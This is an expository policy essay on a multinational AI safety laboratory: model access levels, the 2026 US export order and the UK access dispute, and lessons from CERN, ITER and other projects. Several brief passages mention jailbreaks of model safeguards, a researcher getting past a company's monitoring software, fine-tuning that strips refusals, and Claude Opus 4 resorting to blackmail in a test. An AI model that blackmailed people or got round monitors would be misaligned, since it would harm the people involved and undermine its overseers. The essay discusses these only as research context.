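Ho and colleagues saw two main obstacles to an AI Safety Project. It might draw experts away from the companies, and those experts might then lack access to the companies' models. A laboratory without that access could still do theoretical work and study open-weight models, which anyone can download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one such model, Llama 3.1 405B.

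Companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models private. Even a very good researcher can't tell by studying an older model whether a new one could help someone attack a power grid.

### Five levels of access

"Model access" covers several quite different permissions:

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send the model requests and read its replies | Does an agent obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file? |
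| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, perhaps on the company's own servers | Has the model lost a dangerous skill, or only learned to refuse? |
| Internal activations | Read the numbers the model calculates while it works | Did the model behave well because it recognised a test? |
| Weights | Run, alter and retrain the model on the researcher's own computers | Which internal parts produce a deceptive answer? |
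| Training records | See the training data, the methods and earlier saved versions | When in training did the model start to blackmail people, and what had it just learned? |

Ho and colleagues thought researchers could develop evaluations and red-teaming methods with API access alone, which lets a program send requests to a model on the company's servers.

An ordinary customer's access is not enough to test for dangerous skills. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are identical except for their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Fable doesn't respond to requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and it gives deliberately weakened answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. A tester who had only Fable could measure how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do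 if someone bypassed them. A safety researcher who asked Fable for help with a training experiment might get a weakened answer.

Fine-tuning can reveal skills that a model's refusals hide. Suppose a model refuses every request to write malicious software, but starts to comply after a researcher briefly trains it on similar, harmless programming tasks. The model already had the skill, and a little training was enough to remove the refusals.

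Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model and read its activations without asking the company. But the weights don't come with the training records. If a model does very well on a biology test, a researcher may need the records to find out whether the test questions were in its training data.

Not everyone at a shared body would need all five levels of access. An evaluation team could work by querying a version of the model without safeguards and doing some fine-tuning. An interpretability team would need activations or weights, and only people investigating the origin of a behaviour would regularly need the training records.

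### Why companies and governments hold back

Ho and colleagues listed three ways a Safety Project could leak a company's secrets. A participant could illegally copy the weights, clone the model by training another one on its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to build something similar. Even query access carries some commercial risk, because it can allow cloning. Their example was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

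Theft of the weights is worse, because a thief could train away the model's safeguards and run it where the company could neither monitor it nor get it back. A private model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a portable hard drive, since 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The risk of a model's weights leaking grows with the number of people who have access to them. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with ten people and 9.5% with 100.

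Some models also have skills that their makers don't want to spread. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered the Mythos model so disruptive that it gave access to only a handful of organisations. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it. To study these skills, a shared body would need the version without safeguards, which would do the most damage if it leaked.

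Governments also worry about each other, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a country repair its own systems but also break into another country's. Even allies may each want to use such a model first. If rival states joined the same institution, each would have to trust that the others' researchers had come only to study safety. Ho and colleagues suggested that their Frontier AI Collaborative might need to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

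### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

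Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the order, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every customer's nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process, which it said the government had not followed.

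A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. Another speaker said the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber skills. Both accounts could be true, since a narrow jailbreak can still be harmful.

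The US Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had worked with regulators on the safeguards and added a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

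If 30 of a shared body's 100 researchers were American, a similar order would make the other 70 lose access overnight. Putting the laboratory in California wouldn't help, because the June order covered foreigners inside the United States. Seconding the researchers to Anthropic wouldn't help either, because the company's own foreign staff lost access.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A shared body with such controls could at least keep its American staff working, but some colleagues would be unable to look at each other's experiments.

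### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. Eight days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

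Anthropic's launch announcement acknowledged that only a set of American organisations had the model, and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to others, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Britain's Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and said the UK AI Security Institute was still collaborating closely with the company. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that others in Britain feared Washington would become the only place where frontier models were reviewed.

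On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

If so, companies had not previously applied the policy in a way that kept Britain out. The institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in early September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. Perhaps American officials had finished with those models sooner.

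On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. If it received the model only after the announcement, it waited at least 41 days from the launch.

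Britain lost access even though it is a close American ally with a well-funded institute that the companies respect. Ho and colleagues imagined that a Safety Project would get its models through agreements with leading developers. After 2026, it would also want a written agreement with the US government, covering staff of every member nationality. Washington might well refuse, and even if it agreed, a later administration could withdraw.

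### What the 2023 safeguards would cost

Ho and colleagues proposed reducing the security risks by restricting membership, keeping sensitive information in separate compartments, controlling how researchers use the models, reviewing the work internally, and using older models where possible. Each measure would help but would also make the research harder or less useful.

A smaller membership means fewer governments that might misuse what they learn, but also fewer experts to recruit. Ho and colleagues wanted membership to become broad eventually, so that developers around the world would recognise the research and use it. Chinese companies, for example, might ignore safety advice from a laboratory that excluded Chinese scientists. Even a small membership would not guarantee access, because the June order made no exception for allies.

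Compartments limit how much any one person can leak, but they also limit how much colleagues can help each other. A laboratory of 100 people has 4,950 pairs who could discuss their work. Dividing it into ten sealed teams of ten leaves only 450 pairs, or 9%. Most of the lost pairs would have had little to discuss. Still, Ho and colleagues expected faster exchange of findings to be one of the Project's main benefits, and compartments would reduce that benefit.

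"Structured access" means researchers can do certain things with a model without getting a copy of it. The company might keep the weights on its own servers, run an interpretability team's experiments there and send back the results. This is probably the most promising safeguard, because it can let researchers examine activations and fine-tune the model without the weights leaving the company.

The company would still control which experiments were possible. It could also see the body's tests and use them to train the next model, which might then pass without being any safer. A contract could forbid this, but the body would struggle to check whether the company complied. For the most sensitive tests, a secure room with its own computers and no outside connection would be better, if a company agreed to put its model's weights there.

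Internal review can stop dangerous details from reaching the public, but it delays publication, and other scientists can't repeat an experiment if reviewers remove the details needed to do so. Ho and colleagues wanted the reviews to leave room for proper scientific scrutiny. One way would be to let a second team inside the laboratory repeat the work before anyone publishes a shortened version.

Older models are safer to work on because their secrets lose value. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model cost $100 million to train, a rival could match it for about $10 million two years later, so it would gain much less by stealing the original.

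They thought older models might be good enough for some interpretability research. For some questions, an older model is better. Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test and its recent successors don't, so a researcher who wants to know what happens inside a model when it blackmails someone should study Opus 4.

But researchers can't use an older model to study a problem that only appears in more capable ones. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, a model two years behind the frontier could complete tasks only a hundredth as long as the newest model. A researcher studying how an agent behaves over several weeks of unsupervised work would learn little from a model that can't stay on task for more than a few hours.

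### Government evaluators inside companies

Some American proposals would instead send the experts to where the models are. On 19 November 2026, three members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require frontier companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

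A discussion draft that followed in early December would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, neither of which is law, as the two strongest AI bills so far. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

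In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside the companies. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei has an interest in rules acceptable to Anthropic, but his proposal would let officials into his own company.

Evaluators inside a company could learn things that even full access to its models wouldn't show. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next frontier model by six weeks, and might delay it further if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outside testers can't query a model that doesn't exist yet, but evaluators inside the company could examine the unfinished safeguards,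 ask the engineers what worried them and tell the government whether the company was ready.

Model weights could also stay with the companies that developed them, which would remove much of the security objection. METR's researcher, working inside Anthropic, found ways past its monitoring software in only a few weeks. A permanent evaluator could repeat that kind of test whenever the company changed the software.

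Stationing experts at companies in this way would do little to pool them, though. If five companies each had four evaluators, the government would need 20 people, and the American centre's whole budget would pay for about 28 at METR's rates. Each group would know one company very well, but if trade secrecy stopped the groups from talking to each other, an evaluator at OpenAI might spend a month on a problem that the group at Google DeepMind had already solved.

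A common employer could rotate evaluators between companies and let them compare methods, incidents and failed tests without revealing how a company trains its models. An evaluator who moved every six months would see four companies in two years, and could recognise when one was doing unusually badly. The companies would resist rotation, since an evaluator who knows four companies' secrets could take them to a fifth. A waiting period before evaluators could join an AI company would reduce this risk, but would also make the job harder to fill.

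Even with rotation, the American proposals would pool people within one country. The US government might accept a few British or Canadian evaluators on secondment, but after the June order it seems very unlikely to let citizens of every member state work inside OpenAI. The evaluators would also spend most of their time checking particular models, leaving little time to develop new alignment methods or do research that takes years.

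A shared body could do that longer research on open-weight and older models, with structured access to newer ones when a result needed checking. It could also borrow evaluators between their company postings, when they would know more about current models than almost anyone else outside the companies. This would require the law that sends them into the companies to specify in advance what they may later tell foreign colleagues.

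## What earlier multinational laboratories achieved

Nobody has yet built a shared AI laboratory like the ones Ho and colleagues described, so supporters cite projects in other fields. Abecassis and colleagues name CERN and Airbus as precedents, while others prefer Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite network. Supporters also often cite ITER and the Human Genome Project. Most of these projects pooled money and equipment more than scarce experts, and some took far longer than others to produce results.

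### How CERN began

European physics lost many of its best people to the United States during the Second World War. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* says the founders had two aims, to stop this "brain drain" and to help unite post-war Europe. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, emphasizes equipment more. A new accelerator in California began producing discoveries in 1947, and by about 1950 no European country seemed willing to pay for a machine that could compete. Europe still had good physicists but little equipment for them, so a shared machine might persuade them to stay. It's less clear that shared equipment would do the same for AI safety, since METR says it can raise money but can't find enough people.

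The early steps took several years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1949 | The physicist Louis de Broglie proposes a European research institution |
| June 1950 | UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, backs regional laboratories |
| February 1952 | Eleven governments agree to set up a provisional council |
| July 1953 | Twelve countries, now including Britain, sign the permanent Convention |
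| September 1954 | The Convention takes effect, and CERN has 120 staff |
| 1957 | The first accelerator starts work |
| August 1958 | Physicists make the first major discovery |
| November 1959 | The second, much larger accelerator reaches full energy |

CERN's first major discovery came eight years and eight months after de Broglie's proposal. An AI Safety Project that took as long, counting from Ho and colleagues' July 2023 paper, would have its first major result in March 2032.

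CERN would have been slower still if its founders had waited for legal permission. Kowarski, one of the founders, says governments ratified the provisional agreement in under three months because it required so little money. The provisional body then hired staff, drew up plans and chose Geneva as the site before the members signed the permanent Convention. While they were ratifying it, the provisional body set up a temporary laboratory in Geneva and prepared the site. It spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of the 130 million its planners expected to need over seven years. Young scientists and engineers left secure jobs for Geneva on the strength of a "moral commitment", and builders began digging four months before CERN legally existed. If ratification had failed, the members would have lost the money they had spent, and the recruits would have lost their careers in Geneva.

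Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, chose CERN's first expert advisers himself, whereas similar projects usually began with official experts who spoke for their governments. Auger's advisers agreed on two machines: a conventional one that would let European physicists start experiments early, and one "second to none in the world". Kowarski thought this ambition was a large part of CERN's appeal. An AI safety laboratory would struggle to find a goal as easy to picture.

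CERN's theory group, led by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, started at once because it didn't need an accelerator. It also arranged for experimenters to train at existing laboratories in Liverpool and Uppsala. Giuseppe Fidecaro, who helped make CERN's first major discovery, had spent two years at Liverpool's accelerator before arriving in Geneva in 1956. National laboratories gave CERN people who already knew how to use its equipment.

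### What CERN discovered

Fidecaro and four colleagues were looking for a rare way that a particle called the pion breaks up. Theory predicted it, but nobody had seen it, and a Chicago team using an enormous magnet had failed to find it the year before. According to CERN's *A first discovery*, some visitors thought the Geneva team's detector looked simplistic compared with that magnet, but it was complex for its time. The team built it partly from equipment they already had, and announced the result about a month after their first beam. Fidecaro called the approach "typical of a university lab", but the team needed CERN's accelerator.

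The larger accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, was the most powerful in the world for a few months, according to Genève internationale's *24-25 November 1959*. It used a new way of keeping the beam narrow that physicists at Brookhaven, an American government laboratory, had invented in 1952. They shared the idea with CERN and then built a similar machine, but CERN finished first in what Kowarski called "a friendly race".

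Brookhaven then made more of the famous discoveries. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that work on its machine had led to three Nobel Prizes by 1988. CERN was the first to collide two beams of protons, in 1971, but Physics World notes that Brookhaven beat it to the discovery of the charm quark. CERN (2003) describes its discoveries of neutral currents in 1973 and of two particles a decade later as a "watershed" in its fortunes. CERN's first Nobel Prize came in 1984, 30 years after its founding. Pooling got Europe a world-class machine on time, but it took much longer to develop a group of physicists who used it as well as the Americans used theirs.

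To judge what Europeans would have done without CERN, the right comparison is with their national accelerators, not Brookhaven. France's own accelerator of the late 1950s reached 3 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and one that Britain opened a few years later reached 7 GeV. CERN's Proton Synchrotron reached 24 GeV, which allowed experiments that European countries could not have done separately.

CERN eventually overtook the United States in particle physics. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant American collider while CERN was planning a similar one at about an eighth of the cost, according to Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Much of the saving came from using a tunnel CERN had already dug, and its collider was less powerful. But Frazier reports that CERN researchers believed the brain drain had reversed, with more top American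 physicists working in Europe than top European physicists working in the United States. If they were right, CERN had achieved one of its founders' aims after about 40 years.

### Money, votes and staff at CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each country's contribution on its national income over three years. In 2025 Belgium's share was 34.4 million Swiss francs and Estonia's was 2 million, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. Every member country has one vote, which it loses if it falls more than two years behind with its payments, unless the other members make an exception.

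Frazier points out that CERN's members have no guarantee that their companies will win contracts worth as much as they contribute. The CERN Convention's staff rules contain no national quotas and forbid employees to take instructions from any government. CERN employs only a few thousand people, but Frazier puts the number of researchers who work with it at around 12,000, from more than 70 countries. Most keep their jobs elsewhere, so their home institutions don't lose them.

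The Convention also bans military work and requires CERN to make its results public. This was possible because the founders had chosen their subject carefully. Kowarski explains that governments would spend money on atomic energy but kept it secret. High-energy physics was close enough to atomic energy to benefit from that enthusiasm, but it was sufficiently removed from bombs to escape most of the secrecy. A safety laboratory could partly copy this choice of subject by starting with open-weight models.

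Even at CERN, member states can withhold information for security reasons, and the CERN Convention does not override their immigration laws. A treaty with the same terms would not have protected foreign researchers from the American order of June 2026 that cut off their access to Anthropic's models.

### ITER

ITER is an experiment in southern France that aims to get much more energy out of nuclear fusion than it takes to heat the fuel. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested an international fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. They expected to switch the machine on in 2016 and to spend about €5 billion building it. Under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034. Cost estimates have passed €20 billion.

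ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, by having their own companies make parts of the machine and shipping them to France. The EU provides about 45% of the total and the other six members about 9% each. Because every member wanted its industry to learn the most advanced work, they divided up even single components. European and South Korean manufacturers, for example, split the production of the nine steel sections of the chamber that will hold the hot fuel. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of some sections were too far from the design to weld properly, and engineers later had to lift out one they had already installed.

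If the members had paid in cash, ITER's managers could have hired one manufacturer for the whole chamber and replaced it if the work was poor. Instead, they depend on seven national or regional agencies that answer to their own governments. The true cost is also hard to determine because each member pays its own suppliers in its own currency.

The difficulty of fusion must explain some of ITER's delay. But European countries began building JET, a smaller fusion experiment near Oxford, in 1979 and had it running in 1983. JET had a single site and a largely common budget. A lack of experts doesn't seem to be the main reason for ITER's problems either, because its members already had large fusion programmes.

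### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part, without a common employer or a shared laboratory. They divided up the chromosomes, and in 1996 the main centres agreed to release new sequences within 24 hours, so researchers did not have to wait for a rival's paper.

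In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. The Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for much of the British work on the public Human Genome Project, increased its funding within days. By March 1999 the public project had moved up its target for a rough draft to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years early.

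Competition from Celera made the public Human Genome Project faster. It also led the project's centres to release a draft full of gaps, which they spent nearly three more years filling. Celera used the public data, so it is hard to say how either would have done alone. Only the public project gave all its results away, and a company that had won outright would probably have charged for them.

Skilled people mattered less than the founders might have expected, because both sides came to rely on the same new automated sequencing machines, which let each technician read far more DNA.

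### Airbus and Intelsat

Airbus combined the aircraft industries of countries that could not compete with American manufacturers on their own. A French and a German company formed it in 1970 with equal shares, and its first airliner entered service in 1974. Spanish and British companies joined later with 4.2% and 20%. Each partner made particular parts, with the British company making the wings. Because the partners were suppliers as well as owners, they had good reason to hide their costs from one another. Airbus became a single company only in 2001, and dividing the work caused trouble even after that. The A380 fell badly behind schedule in 2006, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring didn't fit. The partnership still worked commercially, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

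Intelsat was much quicker. Eleven countries set it up in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the following April. Votes depended on investment, which gave the United States about 61% of them at first, and an American company managed the system. Other members disliked this, and new agreements that reduced American control took effect in 1973. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for an American-led AI project in which other countries would influence only a few important decisions. Intelsat's speed is a little misleading as a precedent, though, because American engineers had already developed the satellites. The members pooled money and customers, and had little need to gather scarce researchers.

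### The atomic authority of 1946

The closest precedent for worries about recruiting safety experts comes from a proposal for an international atomic authority that was never created. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that this authority own the world's uranium and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. The report rejected a system based on inspection alone, partly because this would require large numbers of very able people, perhaps 300 inspectors for a single plant of one type. The work "would not be attractive to the type of personnel essential for the job".

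*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore recommended that the international authority develop atomic energy as well as police it. The report compares development to air transport, a growing industry that attracted able young people, and enforcement alone to the squads that hunted for alcohol under Prohibition.

Research would also make the inspectors better at their job. They could not look for a device if they did not know the principle behind it, so the authority "must itself be active in research and development". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* even proposed that the authority study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a supposedly safe material turned out to be dangerous. Its scientists could visit other countries' reactors to give advice, and would notice anything suspicious there.

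Nobody tested this argument, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since recruited inspectors for decades, although their job is narrower. The argument does fit what is known about AI evaluators. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both attracted able researchers, and both do research as well as testing. A shared body that only checked other people's models would probably find it harder to hire good researchers, and its staff would soon fall behind the companies they were checking.

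### What made some projects faster

The time from formal founding to a first useful result varied enormously:

| Project | Founded | First useful result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 1964 | Satellite in orbit, 1965 | Under a year |
| CERN | 1954 | Working accelerator, 1957 | About 3 years |
| Airbus | 1970 | Airliner in service, 1974 | 3 to 4 years |
| Human Genome Project | 1990 | Rough draft, 2000 | 10 years |
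| ITER | 2006 | Research planned for 2034 | 28 years |

The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, and CERN's figure leaves out more than two years of provisional work. But the projects' histories suggest why some lost less time than others.

How much each site's work depended on the others' mattered more than the number of sites. The genome centres could be on different continents because a team in Japan could sequence its part of a chromosome without knowing what a team in Texas was doing. Teams building ITER's chamber can't work that independently, since every section has to fit its neighbours. Some AI safety work could be divided as the genome was, with ten institutes each writing fraud tests in their own languages and combining them at the end. Training one model with new safeguards is more like building the chamber, so a shared body would do better to keep that team in one place.

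National shares of the work did the most obvious damage at ITER, where they determined who made which part. Dividing jobs by country causes a milder version of the same problem. Under the ITER agreement, the director-general must hire people on their qualifications but also consider how posts are distributed in relation to members' contributions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for recruitment to give "much weight to geographical and national distribution". With so few technical safety researchers, a body that reserved jobs for each member's citizens might leave posts empty while turning away good applicants from countries that had already filled their share.

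CERN's founders gave its first technical leaders unusual freedom to hire their own staff and make many of their own rules. At first these leaders worked part-time from seven different countries, which Kowarski called "a disruptive factor". From October 1953 the team designing the larger accelerator worked together in Geneva. Its resident leader died a few months later, and his successor, John Adams, led the project to completion. The first director-general, the Nobel Prize winner Felix Bloch, stayed for less than a year, and construction went on without him. A shared AI body might likewise gain more from good leaders for its main teams than from a famous director.

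Openness saved time as well. CERN was able to build its larger accelerator partly because Brookhaven told it about a new invention, and the genome centres used each other's results within a day. A laboratory that studied private AI models would lose some of this advantage.

### Why AI is a harder case

Frazier agrees that research on AI risks needs an international body, but thinks a copy of CERN is unlikely to work. CERN began with a small group of neighbouring countries that had similar aims. An AI body would need more members and the cooperation of companies, and its members would find it harder to agree on its purpose. Some might want it only to test models, while others might want it to invent safeguards as well. Frazier also doubts that governments would hand over their best people and computers while competing with each other. France and South Korea both want to be leading AI powers,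 and even allies restrict each other's researchers. American law, for example, keeps Japanese citizens out of some sensitive government-sponsored research.

Frazier's preferred model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which asks experts to assess existing research. Such a panel would be cheaper and wouldn't require anyone to move. But the climate panel relies on volunteers and normally takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. AI experts would have to report much more often, and Frazier accepts that few would give up weeks or months of their time without pay. A similar effort has since begun with the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first came out in January 2025. Panels like these can tell governments what researchers already know but can't run new experiments. Frazier seems to recognize this too, and concludes that gathering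 experts in one place, or setting them a common question, "can and must be pursued".

Frazier was too pessimistic in arguing that a country on its own lacks the money, expertise and independence for good risk research. The UK AI Security Institute has since shown that one country can recruit able researchers from abroad and test the most advanced models. The institute's trouble getting access to Mythos 5.1 supports a different argument for an international body, that one country may not have enough influence to keep its access.

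CERN's main rival was a public laboratory that shared ideas with it, not a group of companies that were already far ahead. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1.08 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, while the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, about 7% as much. If those six pooled their chips, they could still do a great deal of safety research, but they would need American companies' permission to do it on the best American models.

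AI research also has immediate commercial and military uses. Measuring how pions decay gave no country an advantage over another, but a reliable way to make a model reveal software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. The Human Genome Project is a closer commercial comparison because it had a private rival. It kept up partly by giving its results away, which would be reckless with a method for finding software flaws.

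CERN's first accelerator ran for 33 years, long enough to more than make up for a slow start. AI changes faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. A shared AI body couldn't spend three years building its main instrument, but it might not have to, because it could rent computers and begin with existing models. The most useful part of CERN's history may be the two years before it legally existed. Member governments could pay for a few teams inside the British institute or a university now, as CERN's founders did in Copenhagen, and negotiate the treaty while those teams worked.

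## Proposals for a multinational laboratory that builds frontier models

A shared body that rented computers and began with existing models would still need companies' permission to study the newest ones. Several groups have proposed that such a body train its own frontier models. Their plans differ on who should join, especially the United States, and on what would happen to the companies that build such models now.

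### Why build models at all?

A laboratory that trains a model can use its weights, its training records and every earlier saved version without asking anyone. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues warned that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could find their access restricted or cut off. Their argument became stronger less than a year later, when Britain's institute had to wait for Claude Mythos 5.1. A country that avoided foreign AI to escape this risk might see its economy and armed forces fall behind.

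Owning its models would not make the laboratory fully independent. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that it would, in practice, need American GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) for computing power. The US government could block sales of these chips. But chips already delivered would keep working, whereas a company can cut off access to a model overnight.

Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, since anyone can download and keep them. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences restrict their use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes, and that governments may stop companies from releasing more dangerous models. They also say open models are behind the best private ones, though their memo puts the gap at more than six months in one place and at only three months for some capabilities in another. A new laboratory would need much longer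 than six months to catch up.

The main advantage of training a model for safety research is that researchers can watch a bad behaviour appear and then change the training to find the cause. They can't do this if they only have the finished weights of someone else's model. A fairly modest model would be enough for many of these experiments, so this is a better argument for training some models than for training the most powerful ones.

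The other common argument is that top researchers go where the best models are made. *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, argues that a public laboratory would have to match the access to compute that has drawn academics to companies.

The argument that a laboratory must build frontier models to attract researchers probably holds for people who invent new ways to train models. It is weaker for people who test models, since the UK AI Security Institute has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without building a frontier model.

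Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best safety engineer in the world can currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable model. If the leading projects merged, that engineer could work on the model that mattered most. A merged project with a large lead could also take its time when it found a problem. This argument applies only to a project in the lead, so it doesn't give countries that are behind a reason to start another one.

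### Two plans without the United States

Abecassis and 28 co-authors want bridge powers to form a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member country, so that each facility has enough good researchers. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people, and could receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions. The laboratory would run many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. Its appointed leaders would make day-to-day decisions without waiting for every member to agree.

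Abecassis and colleagues based their comparison of countries' options on an earlier proposal, *Airbus for AI*, by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025). The plan is for a laboratory with public and private partners, serving "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain. According to Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a summary of the plan, these countries already spend billions on national AI strategies but coordinate them poorly. The plan puts more emphasis than Abecassis and colleagues do on open infrastructure that others can use.

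In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht describes what each democracy could contribute. Europe has money and industry but no frontier laboratory and too little compute to train a frontier model. Canada and Britain have technical talent, Japan and South Korea make important parts of the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres. These strengths complement each other, but that also means any member that left would take something the others needed.

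Juijn and colleagues propose a laboratory that would start with the European Union alone and let like-minded countries join later. Researchers would work at one "talent hub" in an attractive city with good transport, while one to five computing sites could be built wherever land and clean electricity were available. The laboratory would divide its compute among three to ten research programmes. One might try to prove mathematically that a system can't leave set limits, and another might study the internal workings of models, which needs a lot of compute.

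Private companies would help pay for the laboratory and turn its research into products. They could use its less sensitive work, including most interpretability research, but models with dangerous capabilities would be kept under much tighter security.

Juijn and colleagues expect the laboratory to employ 3,000 people. If a tenth of them worked mainly on safety, the laboratory would have 300 safety staff, a third of the number of technical safety researchers who probably existed worldwide in 2025. Whether this helped the field would depend on how many of the 300 were new to it.

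### Two plans led by the United States

Brundage wants the American government, the leading companies and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands to join from the beginning, and every other country to join eventually. The members would first secure their chips and data centres against theft by a hostile state. They would then work together on safety, with each company's experts attacking the other companies' models. They would wait until after this to combine their compute and technical secrets and build much more powerful AI. Finally, they would share the benefits around the world.

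Companies could hand over their resources gradually. One might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Alternatively, they could sign promises that become binding only if enough others sign. Governments would probably have to give them special permission under competition law to cooperate. Brundage gives no budget for the whole project.

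Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific about votes. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries that stopped training frontier models would share 10%. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but not vote.

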